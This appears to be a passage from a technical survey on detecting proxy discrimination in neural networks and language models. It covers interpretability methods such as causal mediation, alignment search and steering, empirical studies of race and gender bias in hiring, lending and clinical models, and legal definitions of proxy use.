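Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, changing each profession to "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 225 for the largest. It was only 0.12 for a small version with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

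A large total effect alone is not evidence of a stereotype. If the model had assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" after "nurse", the total effect would still have been 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, because "he" is the correct pronoun for a man. The units that carry the effect may therefore partly record the ordinary meaning of "man". Their location is consistent with this. In the small model, changing 4 percent of the units was enough to reproduce the total effect, and more than half of those units were in the first two layers, where the model has done little more than look up the word.

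Changing single units had very little effect. In the small model, the indirect effects of all the units, measured one at a time, added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers changed all of them together. Part of this gap may arise because the effects are measured as ratios. If 40 units each raised the ratio by 10 percent, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 45. Even so, an auditor who tested only single units would have found almost no effect.

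Testing one component at a time worked better for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The experiments gave the model sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and measured whether it continued with "was caring" or "was screaming". The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect. In the small model, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

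### From units to directions

Researchers now often swap directions instead of single units, commonly with distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed. The researcher starts with pairs of inputs and works out what the network should output if it stores a particular fact and that fact is swapped between them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes how a training algorithm then adjusts a direction until swapping it produces those outputs, without changing the network itself. If one direction isn't enough, the algorithm can learn several at once.

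This can find a proxy that no single unit represents. But the algorithm selects directions only by whether they change the output in the desired way, so it may find one that does so through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### Later layers can compensate

A test can also miss a part that the network relies on. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

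*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a well-studied case in which three attention heads help GPT-2 choose "Mary" to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57 on its internal scale. Disabling all three heads changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

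The same can happen in networks that make predictions from tables, the kind of data lenders use. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined several such networks and found cases where skipping a layer made the prediction at that point much worse but left the final prediction almost unchanged. In one of the networks, TabPFN 2.5, predictions usually did not recover from damage to the early layers.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is a counterweight that is always active. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and measured how much each unit or direction supported the right answer at different doses of the main signal. Within the normal range, this support was close to a straight line:

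support = own + γ × dose

For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit opposes the right answer by 2 at the normal dose of 1. Reducing the dose to 0 removes the main signal, and the unit now supports the answer by 1. The unit follows the same rule at both doses, even though the change looks like a repair. Of the 81 parts they tested, 52 were counterweights like this, 16 moved with the main signal and 13 showed no clear relationship. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also found that layers correct each other during ordinary use, not only after damage.

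On either account, a low influence is weak evidence that a network doesn't use an attribute. The figure is still correct, because influence is defined to let the rest of the model change in response, but it has the same limitation as testing one copy in the majority vote. Replacing several parts together is again the remedy, but there are too many possible groups to try them all.

Gong and colleagues offer a shortcut for an auditor who already knows the main heads. The auditor measures the effect of disabling every other head, first with the main heads working and then with them disabled, and treats the heads whose effect grows most as backups. The number of runs increases in proportion to the number of heads, so GPT-2's 141 other heads need only 284 runs per input. This method had a 94 percent chance of ranking a known backup above another head, compared with 67 percent for the best method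 that used only the intact model.

### Pathways that are normally idle

Swapping a direction can also make a network appear to use information it ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is 0 for every input, so the output equals the third.

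We can also swap the sum of the first two units. An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), so this sum is 1. If we replace it with 5, the sum for an input of 5, and keep the difference between the two units at 1, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same result as replacing the third unit, even though the third unit is unchanged here. The sum carries information about the input because of the first unit, but changing the sum affects the output only through the second.

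The network does use x, so the swap is misleading only about where it does so. But if we delete the third unit, the output is always 0. The sum of the two remaining units is still x, and swapping it as before gives an output of 4. If x were a protected attribute, this sum would pass both halves of the test for proxy use, even though the network no longer uses x. The parasite features found by Sutter and colleagues are similarly misleading.

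Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to store which of two names came first, in a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. They split the direction into a part that can affect the rest of the network and a part that can't. In the table, 0 percent means the swap had no effect on the model's preference for the correct name, and 100 percent means it removed the preference.

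| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the unreadable part | 0% | 0% |
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |

Swapping the whole layer, which includes the direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. If the direction normally carried the information, we would expect swapping the whole layer to have some of the same effect as swapping the direction alone.

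Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They make three main objections:

- The test can condemn a good direction. In the copying network, the third unit obviously carries the signal, but part of its direction is also unreadable. After they removed that part, replacing 1 with 5 gave an output of only 1.8.
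- In GPT-2, the swap flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, so they think the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters, because three such parts together would change the prediction.
- In a second experiment, about factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained in this way may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

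The third objection is convincing, and it applies to any auditor who fits a direction to a few examples. The first is weaker because it holds only if the remaining part of the direction is not rescaled to a length of 1, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. They expected rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it, and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the copying network can't show whether the test works.

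An auditor mainly needs to know whether the network uses the attribute anywhere, rather than exactly where, so it helps to measure the association using only the readable part of a direction. In the network with two units, the readable part is the second unit, which is always 0. It therefore has no association with anything, and the false witness disappears.

### Activations that never occur naturally

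In the copying network, the swap gave the second unit an activation of 2, although every input produces an activation of 0 there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this kind of problem is common. Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. For almost any shape, swapping coordinates between enough pairs of points will eventually produce a point outside it. The researchers also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced unnatural activations.

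Unnatural activations are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. They are a problem if they wake up a unit that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, each with two possible inputs. A network assigns an input to class A if three units have a positive total, and negative activations count as 0. The third unit adds the first two activations from the previous layer and subtracts the other two:

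| Input | Activations in the previous layer | Third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 |

To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns the first B input into the last row of the table. The network now assigns it to class A, but only because of the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. For the second B input, the same change works through the first unit, which the network does use to recognise class A. The decision flips in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from the flips alone which one reflects the network's normal behaviour.

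One remedy is to move the altered activations back to the nearest natural ones, or mixtures of them, before running the later layers. In the example, this stops the first B input from flipping. Another is to add a penalty for unnatural activations when training the direction. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues warn that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because even a small departure from natural activations can activate a silent unit.

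### A direction that can matter may seldom do so

Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations, often to make a language model behave differently. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use it to test for bias in decisions such as lending. They first remove explicit signs of gender from the application. Then they cancel whatever the activations contain along a gender direction and add that direction back at various strengths:

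new h = h − (existing gender component) + λv

The strength λ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with one end masculine and the other feminine. The sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's outputs across these values. The model passes if the slope is close enough to zero.

This improves on swapping in a random donor's value because every application starts from the same neutral point and the auditor controls the size of the change. Cyberey and colleagues also scale the vector so that λ stays within a range they consider valid for the model. But they set this range using texts that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes, and ordinary loan applications may contain much weaker signs of gender.

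Suppose the slope is 20 percentage points per unit of λ. Moving λ from −1 to 1 then changes the predicted risk by 40 points, which is the effect a very strong cue could have. If real applications only produce values between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest difference this would cause between two applicants is 4 points.

The larger figure can still be useful, because an application might contain an unexpectedly strong cue. Cyberey and colleagues report that when inputs contained strong implicit signs of gender, tests based only on inputs and outputs found more bias and came closer to the researchers' own estimates. A slope near zero is harder to interpret because, like the average gradient, it can hide effects that go in opposite directions for different applicants. An auditor should therefore also look at the slope for each application.

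### What to report

An auditor should measure association and influence on the same part of the network. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding a direction for a known concept, across 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions based on differences in activations were best at detecting the concept. Directions based on gradients, which show how activations or weights would have to change to alter the answer, were best at changing the output. An auditor could easily take the association from one direction and the influence from the other, and so report a proxy when neither direction passes both thresholds.

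The report should also include a control that disturbs the network about as much as the real swap. If swapping the race direction changes 10 percent of decisions, but swapping unrelated directions changes 9 percent, most of the effect may come from disturbing the network. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the real set in depth and in how much their removal affected the model. With these sets, their method was no better than chance at finding the backups, so its success with the real set depended on which heads they removed and not only on how much the removal affected the model.

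Readers also need to know how far the auditor moved the activations. The simplest way to show this is to report the range of activations that real people's data produce, the share of replacement values that fall inside that range, and separate results for replacements inside and outside it. A combination of activations can be abnormal even when each value is normal, so the auditor should also check whether the change activates units that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the test in different contexts, because an unnatural activation can have no effect in one context and change the output in another.

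The auditor should report the effect of each part alone and of groups of parts. The largest group doesn't always have the largest effect. In GPT-2, many attention heads reduced the effect on gender when Vig and colleagues added them to the group, so a single test of all 144 could understate the effect of a smaller group. The auditor can detect this by adding parts one at a time, starting with the most influential, and reporting the effect at each step.

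## What the tests find in language models that judge people

Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, and researchers have tried them on loan applications and hospital notes. Since 2025, several groups have changed how such models represent a person's race or sex and checked whether the decision changed. A study has to show two things to establish proxy use: that the part of the model it changed tracks the attribute in ordinary data, and that changing this part by amounts seen in ordinary data alters decisions. Most of the studies establish one of these much more firmly than the other.

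### Loans and verdicts

Cyberey and colleagues steered models along gender and race directions in four simulated tasks: judging defendants, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. They used three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, plus models adapted to law, finance and medicine. They also ran ordinary tests that changed only the input. In admissions and medicine, both methods found little bias, usually less than one percentage point. In the defendant and loan tasks, the two methods often gave different results.

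The loan task used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset, and each model estimated the probability that the applicant was a bad risk. The table shows how much higher this probability was for women than for men, in percentage points, so negative figures favour women. The steering column shows the change per unit of steering strength, so going from the masculine end to the feminine end has twice that effect.

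| Model | Sex stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names given only to one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Stating the applicant's sex made little difference for Llama 3.1, but steering had a sizeable effect. Cyberey and colleagues then removed the stated sex and added first names, using US birth records to measure how feminine each name was. The most strongly gendered names produced a gap of 4.26 points, which they take as evidence that the risk they found through steering was real.

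The second column is probably a better guide to ordinary applications. Names given only to one sex may be unusual in other ways, since the records usually include a few girls even for common boys' names such as James. With the broader set of names, the gap for Llama 3.1 was 1.26 points, much closer to the result of stating the applicant's sex than to that of steering.

This experiment nearly passes both halves of the test. A name's position along the gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given that name, and adding names changed the ratings. But the researchers measured the position while the model completed a sentence about the name's gender, not while it rated a loan. They also didn't check whether the effect of names disappears when the gender direction is held fixed.

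One possible side effect of steering is a change in how much other inputs, such as credit history, affect the ratings. For the five most important inputs, steering changed the share of variation in ratings that each explained by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. Steering therefore seems to have left the rest of the assessment intact.

In the verdict task, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said, in either the African American Language dialect or mainstream English. In Saul-7B, a legal model, the dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering towards the Black end of the race direction raised it by 19.7 points per unit. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the defendant's race instead, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants than for white ones. In the other three models, the conviction rate was also lower for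 Black defendants when the prompt stated race, by 6 to 14 points, but steering raised it by 2 to 7 points.

One possible explanation is that training against discrimination affects how a model responds to a stated race more than to an implied one. Another is that the direction partly represents something else, such as informal speech, because it came from sentences in two dialects. A second direction, based on texts by people writing as members of different racial groups, had similar effects in the three general models but raised Saul-7B's conviction rate by only 4.6 points. The verdict results are therefore better evidence that the first direction influences verdicts than that it is associated with race.

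### Race in clinical notes

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied three models of similar size using toxic statements about minorities and sentences from hospital notes. They trained probes to recognise race, then searched the last four layers for units that write in the same direction as the probe. Some hospital sentences stated the patient's race, while others only implied it through a language or country. When race was only implied, the probes for White patients pointed to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in the data.

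For the toxic statements, Hu and colleagues measured activations without changing them, so the results show only association, and even the association was uneven across groups. Units linked to Latino people responded clearly to text about Latino people in two of the models, while units linked to Asian and Native American people were much less selective.

The researchers asked each model to guess the patient's race from the implied cues in the hospital notes. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For each model's most common kind of mistake, they then set the units for the wrongly chosen race to strongly negative values. At the mildest setting, this corrected all of these mistakes in Qwen2.5, about 80 percent in Llama 3.1 and 75 percent in Mistral. At the strongest setting, 63 percent of Qwen2.5's answers named no race.

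The intervention is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Suppressing units that promote the word "Asian" just before the output is almost guaranteed to make that answer less likely, and the model had only two other options. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test diagnoses or treatment recommendations, so their results show that the units affect what the model says about a patient's race, but not whether they affect decisions about the patient's care.

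Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested clinical judgements in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used published sparse autoencoders for two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given word. The researchers looked for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white from the patient's notes, which stated race in only 4.3 percent of cases. The best feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, so its association with race was modest. It also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

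Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature and asked the models whether the patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing features linked to white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively, so the rise was not just a reaction to any intervention. However, they had chosen the intervention's strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so these figures show how much the feature can change the answers under a strong intervention.

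On more realistic tasks, the researchers switched race features off instead of on. The models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of conditions such as uterine fibroids, or decided whether to give pain medication. Stating that the patient was Black instead of white shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of task and model. Switching off seven to nine race features reduced this shift by about 10 percent in one case and 17 percent in another, and had no effect in the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the shift more in four cases, but overcorrected in the fifth.

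Information about race may be spread across too much of a model for a few features to capture. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that swapping activations in a single layer of OLMo-7B, another open model, consistently changed the patient's gender in case histories the model wrote. Information about race involved several tokens and layers, and the researchers could only partly alter it.

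### Race inferred from applicants' names

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models fictional university and job applications. The only clue to race was the applicant's name. Gemma 2B admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and about 50 percent of applicants with Black names and the same qualifications.

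The researchers used distributed alignment search, the method described earlier for learning which directions to swap, to look for a subspace that, when swapped between two applicants, changed the decision as if their names had been swapped. The best subspace for Gemma used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last token of the prompt. Swapping it produced the expected decision about 85 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the best subspace in Llama 3.2 3B.

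They then gave every applicant the same average values in this subspace, so that the subspace no longer distinguished between races. Their bias score is 0 if applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision whatever their race, and 50 if the model always accepts two of the four races and rejects the other two. The table shows the results in Gemma for a subspace learned from admissions, both on that task and in three new settings. For each, it also gives the more relevant of two controls, removing a random subspace or averaging the entire layer. Brackets show the change in the overall acceptance rate, in percentage points.

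| Setting | Original bias | After averaging the race subspace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 (+5) | Entire layer: 11.9 (−1) |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | Random subspace: 4.0 (+6) |
| Admissions, with the application as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | Random subspace: 6.5 (+23) |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | Entire layer: 5.1 (+16) |

In the original task, the intervention clearly beat the control, which is good evidence that the subspace influenced ordinary decisions. Nguyen and Tan also conclude that the intervention transferred to hiring, but removing a random subspace worked almost as well there. With the list format, the bias score fell mostly because the model began to reject nearly everyone. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire layer worked about as well as the intervention. Transfer was even weaker in Llama.

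The subspace's association with race is less certain. The search selected the subspace for reproducing the effect of a name, not for tracking race, so it may also contain what names suggest about age or social class. The subspace also took up a quarter of a layer, and removing a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject every applicant in the original admissions task, so a subspace this large provides imprecise evidence.

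### Hiring with real résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested larger models on real information technology résumés. They varied the candidates' names and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates. When the researchers added an employer's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared across the models, including commercial ones, and always favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

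The researchers then neutralised race and gender in the open models:

1. Using a separate set of artificial prompts, find the direction in each layer along which the average activations of the two groups differ.
2. Calculate the midpoint between the two averages along this direction.
3. Move every activation to that midpoint, for every token and in every layer, while the model reads a résumé.

If the two groups' averages were 4 and 2, for example, everyone would get a 3. This keeps the altered value between the groups' typical values, whereas steering can push it far outside that range. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and never above 2.5. Mean acceptance rates in the simple setting changed by at most 1.8 points, so the models had not simply started accepting or rejecting everyone.

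In the experiment most similar to the retailer's inference of pregnancies, Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The college was either historically Black or a mostly white one of similar standing in the same city. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Neutralising the race and gender directions mostly eliminated the gap, even though those directions came from prompts that didn't mention these colleges. This suggests that much of the college's effect passed through the models' representation of demographics, although a college can signal other things too.

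This is the strongest evidence of proxy use among these studies, because the intervention used moderate values and removed a gap in realistic decisions. A difference between group averages guarantees some association with race, but not necessarily a strong one. The researchers changed every layer at once, so they didn't identify a single step as the witness.

Setting the directions to the midpoint reduced the models' general ability by varying amounts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5, while Gemma 3's fell by 1.1 in the 27B version and 3.7 in the 12B version. Setting the directions to zero instead left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

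A much larger study of models' inputs and outputs found bias in the same direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose one résumé from each of many pairs that stated the candidates' race, gender and disability status. Models that had gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences, chose women 13 percent more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others.

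In ten comparisons of models with and without post-training, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the disadvantage for disabled candidates 2.5-fold. It also increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent, so much of the growth may come from models responding more to everything in a résumé. The penalty for disability became smaller relative to the weight on qualifications.

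Wang and colleagues also examined activations in an open model, Olmo 3. In its final layers, post-training shifted the contributions of race and gender towards hiring the candidate and the contribution of disability away from it. This pattern matches the decisions, but they did not change the activations, so the result doesn't show that the pattern causes the decisions. The résumés stated the attributes, so the models didn't need a proxy.

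*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for a person's expertise. Steering along it changed hiring decisions in every model tested, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. An auditor who found that this direction was associated with race would still have to measure how much that association affected decisions.

### Large changes and equal approvals

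In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that steering had strong effects in a model that appeared to treat applicants equally. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.1 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.3 percent of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

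The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups and added multiples of it to the activations for individual applications. In the middle layers, adding 40 times this difference changed almost all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants to denials. They concluded that the model holds racial information that can affect decisions but normally suppresses it.

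Adding the difference once would be enough to turn a typical White-named application into a typical Black-named one. On the dose scale described earlier, where the original value is 1 and the matched value is −1, adding it 40 times gives a dose of −79. The smallest change tested, five times the difference, gives −9. The mortgage decisions are better evidence of ordinary influence, and swapping the name changed only 1.5 percent of them.

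Strong steering can easily overwhelm a model. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) steered Llama along a race direction while the model predicted how Americans would vote. The predicted Democratic share was 58 percent without steering, 65 percent at a strength of 1, and 99 percent at a strength of 4. Stronger steering also made the answers less fluent.

Tripathy and Buckmann included a placebo, the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group. It flipped far fewer decisions, but it was also much smaller, and they multiplied it by the same factors, so it disturbed the model less.

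They also report that the effect is asymmetric, because pushing denied Black-named applications towards the White average produced few approvals. Many of these applicants may have had such poor credit that no moderate push could change the result, so the asymmetry doesn't necessarily involve race. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on Black-named applications instead, while in Llama 3.1 8B it mostly made the output incoherent.

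The models always answered "A" to approve and "B" to deny, so steering might have favoured a letter rather than a decision. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) proposes testing for this by keeping the steering the same and changing which label stands for which answer.

### Why the results conflict

The models favour different groups in different studies. Gemma 2B preferred White and Asian applicants in Nguyen and Tan's tasks, while the larger models in the hiring studies preferred Black candidates. Cyberey and colleagues reused Nguyen and Tan's admissions task with other models and found almost no gap. Differences in size and training probably explain part of this. Nguyen and Tan also looked for prompts that produced a racial gap so that they could study its mechanism. Their results therefore show that such a gap can exist, but not how common it is.

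Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of the employer to the prompt was enough to create a large gap within a single model. Removing mentions of diversity from Meta's description made little difference. A finding of no bias therefore applies only to prompts like those tested.

The studies also differ on whether a race direction works in new settings. Karvonen and Marks found theirs using artificial prompts, and it still worked on real résumés, while Nguyen and Tan's subspace often failed when the format changed. Karvonen and Marks used average differences and intervened throughout much larger models. Nguyen and Tan trained a large subspace to reproduce particular decisions at one token in one layer, so the subspace may have fit details of that prompt. No study has compared the two methods on the same model and task, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

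The gap between strong steering effects and weak removal effects is easier to explain, because steering shows only that a direction can change a decision. Removal is more relevant to whether a model uses a proxy in ordinary decisions, although it can leave other copies of the information in place.

### Written reasoning as an intermediate step

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text fits the definition of an intermediate computation, because the model produces it from the application and then uses both the application and the text to choose an answer. An auditor can treat the reasoning as u and test its influence in three ways:

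- **Cut it.** Stop the reasoning early and ask for an answer. If the answer is already the same, the rest of the text probably had little influence.
- **Edit it.** Delete or change one statement, such as a doubt about the candidate's experience, and let the model finish.
- **Replace it.** Give the model the reasoning it wrote for a matched application with a different name, after correcting the name in the text.

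Replacement can separate two routes by which a name might affect a decision. Suppose a model interviews 50 percent of candidates with one set of names and 60 percent with another, although their résumés are identical. The auditor swaps the reasoning and gets these hypothetical interview rates:

| | Reasoning written for the first names | Reasoning written for the second names |
|---|---|---|
| First names in the résumé | 50% | 58% |
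| Second names in the résumé | 52% | 60% |

Changing only the reasoning accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and changing only the name in the résumé accounts for the other 2. The reasoning could have this effect without mentioning race, for example by describing the same work history as "solid" for one group and "limited" for the other. To test whether the reasoning is associated with race, the auditor could remove names and pronouns from it and check whether a classifier can still identify the applicant's group. A page of reasoning might be only weakly associated with race because most of it concerns qualifications, so the auditor should also test individual phrases.

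Existing studies of hiring and healthcare mostly search the model's reasoning for mentions of race. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a review by another model to check the reasoning of three commercial models in cases with significant gaps between demographic groups, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's demographic group.

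This shows that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect the use of a protected attribute. It doesn't show whether the attribute affected the decision through the reasoning or bypassed it. If swapping the reasoning had changed the 63 decisions, the bias would have been present in reasons that looked neutral; otherwise, the stated reasons would have been largely irrelevant to the racial and gender differences.

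Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasoning can affect the gap. With Meta's description in the prompt, commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered immediately, but no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Comparing immediate answers with reasoned ones resembles removing the reasoning entirely, although the instructions also change.

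Ahsan and Wallace report that none of the models' explanations in the belligerence experiment mentioned race, even though they had changed only the race feature. But their prompt required the model to state the patient's race before answering. After steering, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78 percent of the time. The "yes" answers might therefore have been caused by that line rather than directly by the altered activations. An auditor could test this by steering the model while keeping the line as "not mentioned", and then by writing "African American" there without steering.

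Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, come closer to intervening on reasoning. Their method runs the model on two copies of the prompt, one of which has sensitive words masked. Before choosing each new token, it combines the scores from the two copies:

combined score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score

The mask has no effect at λ = 0, and the method uses only the masked copy at λ = 1. The method also rejects tokens that are too unlikely under either the combined scores or the masked copy. Across six models, it reduced standard measures of bias by 30 to 55 percent without a noticeable loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks.

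COFT adjusts both the reasoning and the answer, so its results don't show which one the bias passed through. Both copies also receive the reasoning written so far, so anything there that reveals the attribute also reaches the masked copy. An auditor could adapt the method by using it only while the model writes its reasoning, then restoring the original prompt for the answer. If the gap between groups disappeared, at least part of it must have passed through the reasoning.

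## What a detected proxy shows about discrimination

A detected proxy is a step in a model's computation that tracks a protected attribute and affects the output. This may or may not amount to discrimination. Researchers use the term "proxy discrimination" for several different things, and in most places the legal answer depends on facts that the test does not measure.

### Capacity, use and effect

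In comparing earlier definitions, Tschantz separates the conditions that they combine. The table illustrates four of them with a lender that uses zip codes.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A variable can stand in for the protected attribute | Zip code predicts race |
| Use | The variable affects the model's output | Changing the zip code changes the credit score |
| Effect on outcomes | The output differs between groups | Black applicants get lower scores on average |
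| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the variable because it tracks the attribute | Zip code predicts default only because it predicts race |

The two-part test covers the first two conditions by using association to measure capacity and influence to measure use. It does not require an effect on outcomes, so the masked tree fails it.

A difference in outcomes also doesn't show that the proxy caused it, because another input may be responsible. Tschantz suggests testing this by removing the zip code from some datasets but not others and comparing how often the model's output is correlated with race. If the auditor keeps the model fixed, the experiment shows what this model's use of zip codes contributes. Retraining the model without zip codes tests the learning algorithm instead, and the new model may use another proxy, as the decision tree trained on census data did.

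The choice of conditions affects enforcement. In 2022, Tschantz described a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission policy of bringing cases only if the overall outcome differed between groups. An employer with a masked hiring model would therefore probably not have faced a case from the commission, although workers could still sue without showing a difference in overall outcomes.

### A variable that is useful in itself

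Some variables correlate with race but are useful for another reason. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the allele that causes sickle cell anaemia. The result is associated with race, and a model that predicts the disease relies on it. Tschantz finds it odd to call the result a proxy for race, and even odder to call its use discrimination.

The two-part test might clear this model because the allele is only weakly associated with group membership, not because the allele is medically relevant. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 10 percent of one group and nobody in the other carries the allele. The association is then only 0.04 on the entropy measure, because most members of the first group don't carry the allele.

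Another of Tschantz's examples, in which a model predicts which exit a gym member will use, does not pass so easily. The gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, each next to a different exit. Suppose half of the members are women and the model always picks the exit nearer to the member's locker room. The locker room then has an association of 1 with sex and an influence of 0.5, the same scores as the pregnancy detector in the masked tree. But the model uses the locker room only because of its location.

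One definition that Tschantz discusses, by Kraemer and others, is meant to exclude such cases. It counts a variable as a proxy only if the protected attribute predicts the outcome better than the variable does. Under this definition, neither the genetic test nor the locker room is a proxy. Read literally, though, the definition also excludes every perfect proxy, because a step that always matches pregnancy predicts any outcome exactly as well as pregnancy does.

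### Used because it tracks the attribute

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) separate these cases better by limiting proxy discrimination to variables that are useful to a model because of their link to the protected attribute. Tschantz calls this capacity-induced use. For example, an insurer might find that members of a support group for Huntington's disease have high medical costs. Membership predicts costs because it indicates the mutation that causes the disease.

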